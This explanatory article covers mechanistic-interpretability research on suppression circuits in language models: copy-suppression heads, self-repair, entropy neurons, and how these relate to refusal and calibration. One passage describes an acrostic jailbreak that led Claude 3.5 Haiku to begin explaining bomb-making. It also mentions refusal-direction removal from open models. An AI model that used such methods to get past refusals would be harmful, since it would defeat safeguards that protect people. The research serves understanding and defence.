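# Suppression circuits in language models and their role in refusal, calibration and hedging

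## What suppression means inside a transformer

A suppression circuit is a group of components inside a language model whose main effect is to make some output less likely or some internal signal weaker. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations of neural networks, have found such components in models ranging from GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer model from OpenAI released in 2019, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024. These circuits matter for AI safety because several behaviours developers want involve holding text back, such as refusing a harmful request, admitting ignorance or softening a doubtful claim. A model might do this by inhibiting the unwanted answer, or by detecting something about the request, such as its harmfulness, and switching on a different response. The two mechanisms fail in different ways,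 but a reader can't tell from the model's output which one it used.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small. The stream starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds a vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. Any component can subtract from the stream by adding a negative vector. They noticed some neurons whose output weights point roughly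 opposite to their input weights, which may serve to delete information this way.

At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one raw score per token, the logit. Each token has its own vector in that matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final state of the stream. A component that writes along the vector for "war" raises the logit of "war", and one that writes the opposite way lowers it. The softmax function then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

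*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Attention heads move information between positions. For each earlier position, a head computes an attention score from the residual streams at that position and the current one. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted mix of information from the earlier positions to the current position's stream. The head's QK (query and key) part determines which positions it attends to, and its OV (output and value) part determines what it writes. Because these parts are separable, a head can attend strongly to a word and then write a vector that makes the model less likely to predict it. Neurons are in each layer's feed-forward block, the MLP, and operate on a single position. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and writes a fixed direction scaled by the result.

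A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers also study directions and features. A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which some property varies. The refusal direction, for example, separates a model's average activity on harmful requests from that on harmless ones. A feature is an interpretable unit that an auxiliary network learns to extract. This network can be a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few active features at a time, or a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In the transcoders that Anthropic trained on Haiku, a feature outputs nothing until its input passes a threshold.

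### Four kinds of suppression

The most direct kind of suppression lowers the logit of one token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and", where early components predict a repeat of "love". A late attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the repeated word, which makes "war" more likely. The paper uses the term negative head for any attention head that mainly reduces confidence in particular tokens. Features can have the same effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) often found late-layer features in Haiku that become active just before a certain word and lower that word's logit. Examples are "Austin" in a question about the capital of Texas and "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet. They suspect that these features regulate confidence, but are unsure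 of their exact role.

Flattening acts on all the logits at once. Before the unembedding, LayerNorm centres the final vector and divides it by its standard deviation. If a component adds a large vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, it barely changes any logit directly, but it increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gaps between logits in proportion. The tokens keep their ranking, but the model becomes less confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) described this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, for a few last-layer units called entropy neurons. Researchers usually measure a component's contribution by multiplying its output by the unembedding, which doesn't capture this indirect effect.

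Features can also suppress other features, without acting directly on any logit. In the method of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a feature's input is a sum of contributions, and each contribution from an earlier feature equals that feature's activation times a connection weight, which may be negative. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives +3 from one source, so it is active. If a second source contributes −2.5, the total drops to 0.5 and the feature turns off, which also removes its downstream effects. This kind of suppression can even make an output more likely. In Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions inhibit "can't answer" features, which allows the model to answer.

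Finally, one component can lower another head's attention score for a token, so that the head copies less from it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model ranks "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such examples. Certain late heads, the Name Movers, copy whichever name they attend to. Four earlier heads, the S-Inhibition Heads, detect the repeated name and write a signal into the residual stream that changes the Name Movers' queries, lowering their attention scores for "John". The Name Movers then copy "John" less, and this route doesn't require any component to lower its logit directly.

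Attention scores can also be decomposed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrite each score in Haiku as a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use another method and reach a compatible result, that scores are high where the query and key features align within small subspaces.) Haiku answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in heads that respond to a fitting statement and lowers it in heads that respond to a mismatch. Both effects reverse when the question says "red" instead. When Kamath and colleagues subtracted a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the query position, the first group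 of heads attended less to "banana", the second group attended more to it, and the answer changed to no.

### What output probabilities leave open

Suppose only three words could follow "All's fair in love and", with logits of 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for "peace". The table gives the probabilities before and after three interventions.

| Change | Logits | love | war | peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
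| None | 3, 2, 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Lower "love" by 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Raise "war" and "peace" by 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |
| Halve every logit | 1.5, 1, 0 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Halving keeps the words in the same order, which makes it recognisable. The two middle rows have exactly the same probabilities because their logits differ by a constant 2, which multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor and cancels. Output probabilities alone therefore cannot show whether one answer was suppressed or its rivals were promoted.

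Logits don't settle the distinction either, because their zero point is arbitrary. Analysts often centre them on their mean, which turns both rows into 0, 1 and −1. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so an exact match would require raising every token except "love". But if "war" and "peace" hold nearly all the remaining probability, raising only those two gives a result too close to tell apart in practice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists this among the pitfalls of measuring a model by the log-probability of the right answer: the number can rise because the answer's logit rose or because its competitors' logits fell, and the two probably involve different mechanisms. The same ambiguity affects the difference between two logits and the softmax inside an attention head, where the head may settle on one position because that position's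 score rose or because the others fell.

### Intervening on the model

Researchers can test what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and observing what changes. The simplest method sets the contribution to zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the component's usual output as a constant. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies between inputs, so it barely affects a component that suppresses an output equally hard on every input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how models compensate for missing parts, favours resample ablation, which substitutes the component's activity on other real inputs and averages the effects.

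Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies chosen activity from one run into the other. Copying from a run that lacks the behaviour into one that has it shows whether the original activity was necessary. Copying in the other direction shows whether the copied activity is sufficient. The two results can differ. If either of two components can produce a behaviour alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring either brings the behaviour back. Path patching narrows the intervention to the connection between two chosen components. Wang and colleagues used it to show that the S-Inhibition Heads act through the Name Movers' queries.

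Steering adds a direction or feature to the residual stream during a run, or subtracts one. It takes little compute and often has large effects, but the results are easy to over-interpret. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) begins by noting that the effect varies considerably with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) benchmarked 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, and found that stronger control came with more side effects. No activation-steering method was more effective than prompting without also causing more collateral damage. Heavy steering that removes a refusal may therefore disrupt much else, and a direction that can control a behaviour is not necessarily the one the model ordinarily uses.

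Attribution graphs show which features raised or lowered which others on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder and tracing the connections between its features. The graphs yield hypotheses, which then need testing on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Two limits make the method much better at finding promotion than inhibition. First, it treats attention patterns as fixed, so the basic version cannot show lowered attention scores. Second, it displays only active features, so a feature that others have turned off does not appear unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it. A graph without inhibitory links is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

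### Telling inhibition from positive detection

Three tests identify suppression better than output probabilities do: checking what the model does by default, finding which internal signal changes when the input changes, and removing the suspected suppressor to see what happens.

| Test | If inhibition controls the behaviour | If positive detection controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The signal for the behaviour is on for ordinary inputs | The signal is off for ordinary inputs |
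| Change with the input | The behaviour appears as a suppressor weakens | The behaviour appears as a detector of its trigger strengthens |
| Removal | Without the suppressor, the behaviour appears where it was absent | Removing a supposed suppressor does little; removing the detector stops the behaviour |

Haiku's "can't answer" features illustrate the first two tests. They receive direct input from features that fire on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, which suggests they are active by default. To see what changes with the input, the Anthropic researchers compared questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked for features active in one case and inactive in the other. Comparing such pairs is also the main way to find suppressed features that would not appear in a single graph.

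Removing a component is the most persuasive test and the easiest to get wrong. Models often have backup components that compensate when a main one is removed; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% of the lost effect being restored. A null result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one. Positive results can also mislead, because indiscriminate damage makes a model's predictions more uniform, which can look like the release of a suppressed answer. Comparison with random removals helps, and Stolfo and colleagues compared their six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones. The strength of the intervention also matters. In several of the Haiku experiments, "inhibiting" a feature meant clamping it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it.

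A single mechanism may combine detection and suppression. A harm detector, for example, could inhibit the features that favour compliance. Its activity would then vary with the input, which would look like detection, but removing the inhibitory link would let the model answer.

The distinction matters for safety because it indicates where a behaviour will fail. If a model declines to answer by default and an inhibitor lifts that default, the danger is that the inhibitor fires when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and that they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

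A behaviour that depends on detection fails when the detector misses its trigger or when something overrides the behaviour, as happens when an attacker removes the refusal direction from an open model. Haiku refuses a plain question about making a bomb, but it began to comply when a prompt told it to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The attribution graph suggests that the model assembled the word letter by letter in its output without combining the letters internally, so it had no representation of a bomb request to refuse. Someone monitoring the model's internals could have caught a false signal in the Karpathy case, where a "known answer" feature was active although the model did not know the answer. In the bomb case, even after the model had written the word, the most likely harm-related features reached only about 30% and 10% of their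 strength on the plain question.

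## Attention heads that suppress copied words

The best-understood case of direct suppression is a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, called L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero). Researchers first noticed it because it seemed to make the model's predictions worse.

### Heads that lower the right name

Wang and colleagues came across L10H7 while studying the unfinished sentences about Mary and John. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. To find the heads that affect this difference directly, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, one head at a time, with its contribution on a matching sentence about three unrelated people.

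Replacing the contributions of most heads barely changed the logit difference. Replacing those of the three Name Movers, which copy "Mary" to the output, reduced it sharply. Replacing those of L10H7 or L11H10, two late heads, increased it, so these two heads normally make the model less confident in the right name.

Wang and colleagues named the suppressing heads Negative Name Movers because they behave like Name Movers with the sign reversed. When the researchers passed a name through a Name Mover's output weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time. When they repeated the test on the negative heads with the sign of the weights flipped, the figure was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

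It is odd that training would produce such heads. Training reduces a language model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and a head that lowers the probability of the right answer raises the loss on every one of these sentences. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads might help the model "hedge" by limiting the loss when its answer is wrong. But all their sentences came from 15 templates, so they couldn't tell what the heads do on other text.

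### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues resolved the puzzle by studying L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They found that the head has one main role, which they call copy suppression, and that it works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
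3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

In one web-text sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the earlier layers predicted a second "Adobe", but the actual next word was "passwords". In another, they predicted "cocaine" after "cocaine and", but the next word was "alcohol". In both cases, L10H7 reduced the loss by lowering the predicted probability of the repeated word.

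The same steps produce the strange result in the indirect-object task. The Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Suppressing copied words helps on average, but it does some harm here because the repeated word is correct. The harm is limited, since the model still ranks "Mary" first.

The researchers tested how typical this behaviour is by sampling from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the largest effect. These predictions account for half of the head's benefit to the model. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the ten most likely at the head's input, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of predictions met all three conditions.

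### Evidence from the head's weights

A head's weights are fixed after training, so researchers can calculate its effect for every token in the vocabulary without choosing example sentences. McDougall and colleagues first examined what L10H7 writes (its OV part). They calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to a single token, and repeated this for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. For 84.7% of them, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". On real text, where a position also carries information about its surroundings, the figure was 78%.

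The researchers then examined where the head attends (its QK part). They gave it a query representing a confident prediction of one token and calculated its attention score for every token that might appear earlier in the text. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score, so a prediction of "love" directs the head to earlier uses of "love". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score its predictions, so a head that simply matched similar vectors might have produced this result too. To check this, the researchers replaced the query with a representation of an input token instead of a predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

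Finally, they tested how much of the head's effect on real text comes from copy suppression. They removed everything else the head does. For attention, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. For the output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token the head was attending to. They compared this with replacing the head's whole direct contribution by its average:

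share preserved = 1 − *D*(copy suppression only) / *D*(head averaged out)

Here *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The preserved share was 76.9%, which means that a head that only suppresses copies leaves the model's predictions 23.1% as far from normal as averaging out the head does. In the 1% of cases where L10H7 mattered most, the preserved share was 88.1%.

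### What the 76.9% leaves out

The percentage describes changes in the model's predictions, whether or not they are improvements. McDougall and colleagues also measured the head's effect on loss. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the average effect, but only 45% when they counted the size of the change on each token regardless of direction. L10H7 raises the loss for almost as many tokens as it lowers it for, and copy suppression explains the small effects less well than the large ones.

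The test is also lenient because it keeps whatever attention L10H7 gives to strongly predicted words, without explaining what determines that amount. In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, and the preserved share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% after they allowed for related words and fitted a separate scale and offset for each token in the vocabulary. Something else in the residual stream therefore helps direct the head, but the researchers could not identify it. They also cannot predict exactly when copy suppression will occur in a given text or how strong it will be.

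The head L10H7 also suppresses tokens closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the cases examined on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads in GPT-2 Small, including heads that don't mainly suppress anything, so a share of 50% or 60% would be weak evidence that a head does copy suppression. L10H7 had the highest share, and the case for it is strong because the weights, the examples and the ablation all support the same conclusion.

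### Other tasks and other models

Copy suppression also seems to explain anti-induction, which researchers had described separately. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, induction heads raise the logit of "B", while anti-induction heads lower it. McDougall and colleagues measured anti-induction on repeated sequences of random tokens in models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Heads that scored high on anti-induction also tended to score high on suppressing the right name in the indirect-object task, and L10H7 scored highest on both. Random sequences have no grammar and no people in them, so the head can't be relying on a rule about names.

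The evidence for the mechanism is weaker outside GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out were among the three that suppressed the correct name most strongly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined a negative head in GPT-2 Medium on a second task, in which the model must name the colour of an object from a list. The head had a similar role there but a smaller effect, and most of its attention was on the first token of the prompt. In Pythia models, McDougall and colleagues found only weaker instances of copy suppression. They did not work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or the Pythia models.

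The evidence for larger models is less direct. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, analyzed the output weights of every head in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They checked for 20 relations between tokens, such as a country and its capital or a word and its opposite. They counted a head as suppressing a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, attending to one token would place the other among the tokens whose scores the head lowers most. Between 20% and 36% of the heads they could classify suppressed at least one relation.

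Suppressive output weights therefore appear common in models hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 Small. But the total includes heads that don't suppress copies, such as one that lowers the logit for "Paris" after attending to "France". The method also ignores the QK circuit, so it can't show whether a head attends to a word because earlier layers predicted it, which is the defining step of copy suppression. It is unclear from this evidence whether large models contain close equivalents of L10H7.

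### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues were surprised again when they removed all three Name Movers from GPT-2 Small at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads supply most of the direct support for the right name. Later components had made up for the loss, an effect now called self-repair.

Copy suppression automatically offsets part of the effect of removing the Name Mover heads. Suppose the Name Movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary", and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Without the Name Movers, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads have little to suppress. The logit therefore falls by 2 instead of 3.

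To measure this in the real model, McDougall and colleagues removed the Name Movers and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the total. Both heads normally attend much more to "Mary" than to "John", but this gap almost disappeared, as the explanation predicts, when the researchers replaced the Name Movers' signal with one from sentences about unrelated people.

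Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which begin copying "Mary" once the Name Movers are removed. This raises the logit difference, as does the negative heads' weaker suppression of "Mary".

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| While the Name Movers predict "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" | Attend less to "Mary" |
| Effect of attending to "Mary" | Lower its logit | Raise its logit |
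| After removal of the Name Movers | Attend less, so suppress less | Attend more, so copy more |

The signal that restrains the backup heads is still unknown. L10H7 responds at least partly to the residual stream direction that represents a prediction of "Mary". But when McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the Name Movers' output, most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must be responding to something else the Name Movers write.

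Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. When the researchers ablated a whole attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2 Small. For ablations at middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

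Wang and colleagues had earlier guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backup components. The Chinchilla model's self-repair ruled this out, because DeepMind trained the model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect on general text, removing one head at a time from models in several families. They defined it as:

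self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3. For many late heads, some of the loss was repaired on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head.

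LayerNorm causes part of the repair, without any head or neuron responding to the loss. Removing a head usually makes the final residual vector shorter, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution, including other components' support for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling alone makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the number only a rough guide.

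They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that normally lower the right token's logit but lower it less when a head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's effect, though the neuron varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

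### Why ablation misjudges importance

Self-repair makes two measures of a component's importance disagree. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes after the component is ablated, when everything downstream can react. *The Hydra Effect* found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This contradicted the paper's expectation that the total effect would be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the last layers.

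In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also stops the second from responding, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The first component's importance could reasonably be given as 1, its direct effect in the intact model, or as 0.3, the net effect of removing it.

Ablating one suppressor can understate its effect because another may compensate. L10H7 lowers a word's logit, which weakens the prediction, so L11H10 suppresses the word less. If a researcher removes L10H7, L11H10 suppresses the word more. Some automated methods miss suppressors because they only look for components that support the right answer. Research on refusal has a similar problem, where some features stay dormant until others are removed.

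Ablation is still useful for finding the main parts of a circuit. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they often still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their effects. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components, especially if the model repairs some of them more than others. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which distorts the length of the residual vector most, or holding the LayerNorm scale fixed during the experiment. Path patching also limits the disruption. None of these methods removes the ambiguity when a later component does respond to the change.

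It is unclear why models compensate for a removed head, since no heads are removed in normal use. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer corrects whatever error remains in the current prediction. On this view, a backup head copies "Mary" when no earlier head has done so. They found some support for this, because the backup heads started copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But induction heads don't seem to have backups of this kind, so the idea can't explain the behavior of every head.

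### Why copy suppression develops

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces negative heads, one of which is that they prevent overconfidence. Raising a token's probability from 98% to 99% reduces the loss by only about 0.01 if the token is right. If it is wrong, the probability left for all the other tokens halves, which adds about 0.69 to the loss. A head that holds back near-certain predictions could therefore lower the loss overall. L10H7 does reduce GPT-2 Small's overconfidence, but this might be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason.

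Another theory is that negative heads correct crude copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them, so early heads may learn to predict repeats indiscriminately. Later heads could then learn to suppress repeats that don't fit, such as the second "love" in "All's fair in love and love".

The last theory is that negative heads could cancel a bias toward predicting that the current token will repeat. GPT-2 has this bias because it uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score its predictions. The theory might explain why the strongest negative heads the researchers found were in models with a shared matrix, but it can't explain the negative heads in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

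L10H7's failure to suppress words like "of" doesn't help to choose between the theories. A text that has used "of" once is no more likely to use it again, so the head has no crude copying to correct. But GPT-2 also represents such words with shorter vectors, which could make it less confident about them and less inclined to repeat them immediately. If so, the other two theories would predict the same exception.

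McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying does. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked both through training, using saved checkpoints of three Pythia models and the indirect-object task. They measured how often the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one, where chance is 0.5. All three models started near chance, fell well below it within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and later rose to nearly perfect accuracy. Pythia-160M fell as low as 0.317. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fell below 0.5.

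The model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so it wasn't getting worse in general. Even at its lowest point, Pythia-160M's top prediction was almost always a word other than the two names. It gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%.

To find out what caused the dip, Dahiya and Blondin identified a group of heads in each model that seemed to favour the repeated name. When they replaced each head's output with its average from sentences in which no name repeats, the logit difference moved towards the right name in all three models. They also changed only the name that these heads read at the first mention of "John". The heads then favoured the substituted name, which shows that they were copying.

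Suppression came later. In each fully trained model, the researchers found the head whose removal most reduced the preference for the right name, then examined that head at earlier checkpoints. All three heads attend to the second "John" and lower its logit. In Pythia-160M, the head's attention to the second "John" rose from less than 1% when accuracy was lowest to 85% only 1,000 steps later, as accuracy began to recover.

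They then copied the trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The table shows the average logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, before and after this change.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Logit difference at that point | After the transplant | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.317 | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% |
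| Pythia-410M | 0.293 | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.363 | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% |

Transplanting one head was enough to reverse the average preference in every model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below 0.5 in the two models where the researchers tried it, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of its existing one. In Pythia-410M, adding eight heads that promote the right name raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%, so suppressing the wrong name and promoting the right one both contribute to the final behaviour.

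These Pythia heads have the opposite effect to L10H7 on this task, because they lower the repeated, wrong name while L10H7 lowers the right one. Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether earlier layers' prediction of "John" causes the heads to attend to it. The heads may instead respond to the repetition itself. When the researchers changed the first MLP layer's output to what it would be without a repeated name, the Pythia-160M head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%.

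With that caution, the order of events fits the crude-copying theory best, because harmful copying was present before the heads that counteract it had developed. The overconfidence theory fits these sentences less well. The repeated name was far from certain when suppression began to develop, although the heads may have been learning from other text where a repeated word was close to certain. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar order in two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently. At an early checkpoint, information about the repeated name was already doing harm, but removing the head that would later suppress it changed almost nothing.

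The study doesn't establish why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until the model has learned to copy, or the training text may reward copying sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

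## Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Copy suppression only affects words that are already in the text, but several kinds of neurons in the MLP layers can make a model less confident in any prediction. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a particular set of tokens, entropy neurons shrink all the logits together, and token frequency neurons shift probability between common words and rare ones.

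### Suppression neurons

A neuron always writes in the same direction, so its weights show which tokens it directly affects. Multiplying its output vector by the unembedding matrix gives one number for each token. For a suppression neuron, most of these numbers are close to zero, but a small group of related tokens have large negative values. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) described both suppression neurons and prediction neurons, which raise a set of tokens instead. Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons were more common at the very end.

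*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes another kind of suppression in Meta's OPT models. Some neurons in the early layers activate on a particular token or short phrase and suppress that same token, which removes information about the current word from the residual stream. This probably has little to do with confidence, because it weakens a record of the input rather than a candidate answer.

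The late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire just before "Austin" or "rabbit" and lower that word's logit are more like the suppression neurons in GPT-2. They can't be doing copy suppression, since neither word has appeared in the text yet. If they regulate confidence, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect, removing them on ordinary text should increase Haiku's loss when it is confidently wrong. Researchers have tested entropy neurons in a similar way.

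### Entropy neurons

Entropy measures how spread out a model's prediction is:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Stolfo and colleagues examined a few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the differences between logits. This is strange because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should have shrunk those weights if the neurons did nothing useful.

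Entropy neurons work by the flattening mechanism described earlier. They lengthen the residual vector, so the final LayerNorm shrinks every logit. If the residual vector has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it, the new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, and every logit halves. For the earlier example of "love", "war" and "peace", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, this raises the entropy from 0.71 to 0.95. Real entropy neurons usually have a much smaller effect.

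The mechanism requires directions to which the unembedding matrix barely responds. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen of them, even though it has only 768 dimensions with which to score 50,257 tokens. Stolfo and colleagues computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found that they drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the directions with near-zero values.

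Dropout may encourage this. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the lowest ten or so. But entropy neurons also exist in models trained without dropout.

To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. This is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor frozen at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The difference between the two shows how much of the neuron's influence goes through LayerNorm:

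share through LayerNorm = 1 − direct effect / total effect

Freezing the divisor removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. It removed only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so the entropy neurons in those models must also act in some other way. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a more drastic test, using versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation had no measurable effect, as the explanation predicts. Disabling these neurons accounted for only part of the overconfidence in the models without LayerNorm.

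### When lower confidence reduces the loss

Flattening a prediction raises the loss slightly when the model's most likely token is correct and lowers it by more when an unlikely token is correct. The table shows this for the same three words.

| Actual next word | Loss before halving | Loss after halving | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | 0.349 | 0.604 | +0.255 |
| "war" | 1.349 | 1.104 | −0.245 |
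| "peace" | 3.349 | 2.104 | −1.245 |

Flattening the probabilities helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident but harms one that is already calibrated. If the original probabilities were accurate, halving the logits would raise the average loss by 0.07. If the true frequencies were 50%, 30% and 20%, halving the logits would lower it by 0.19.

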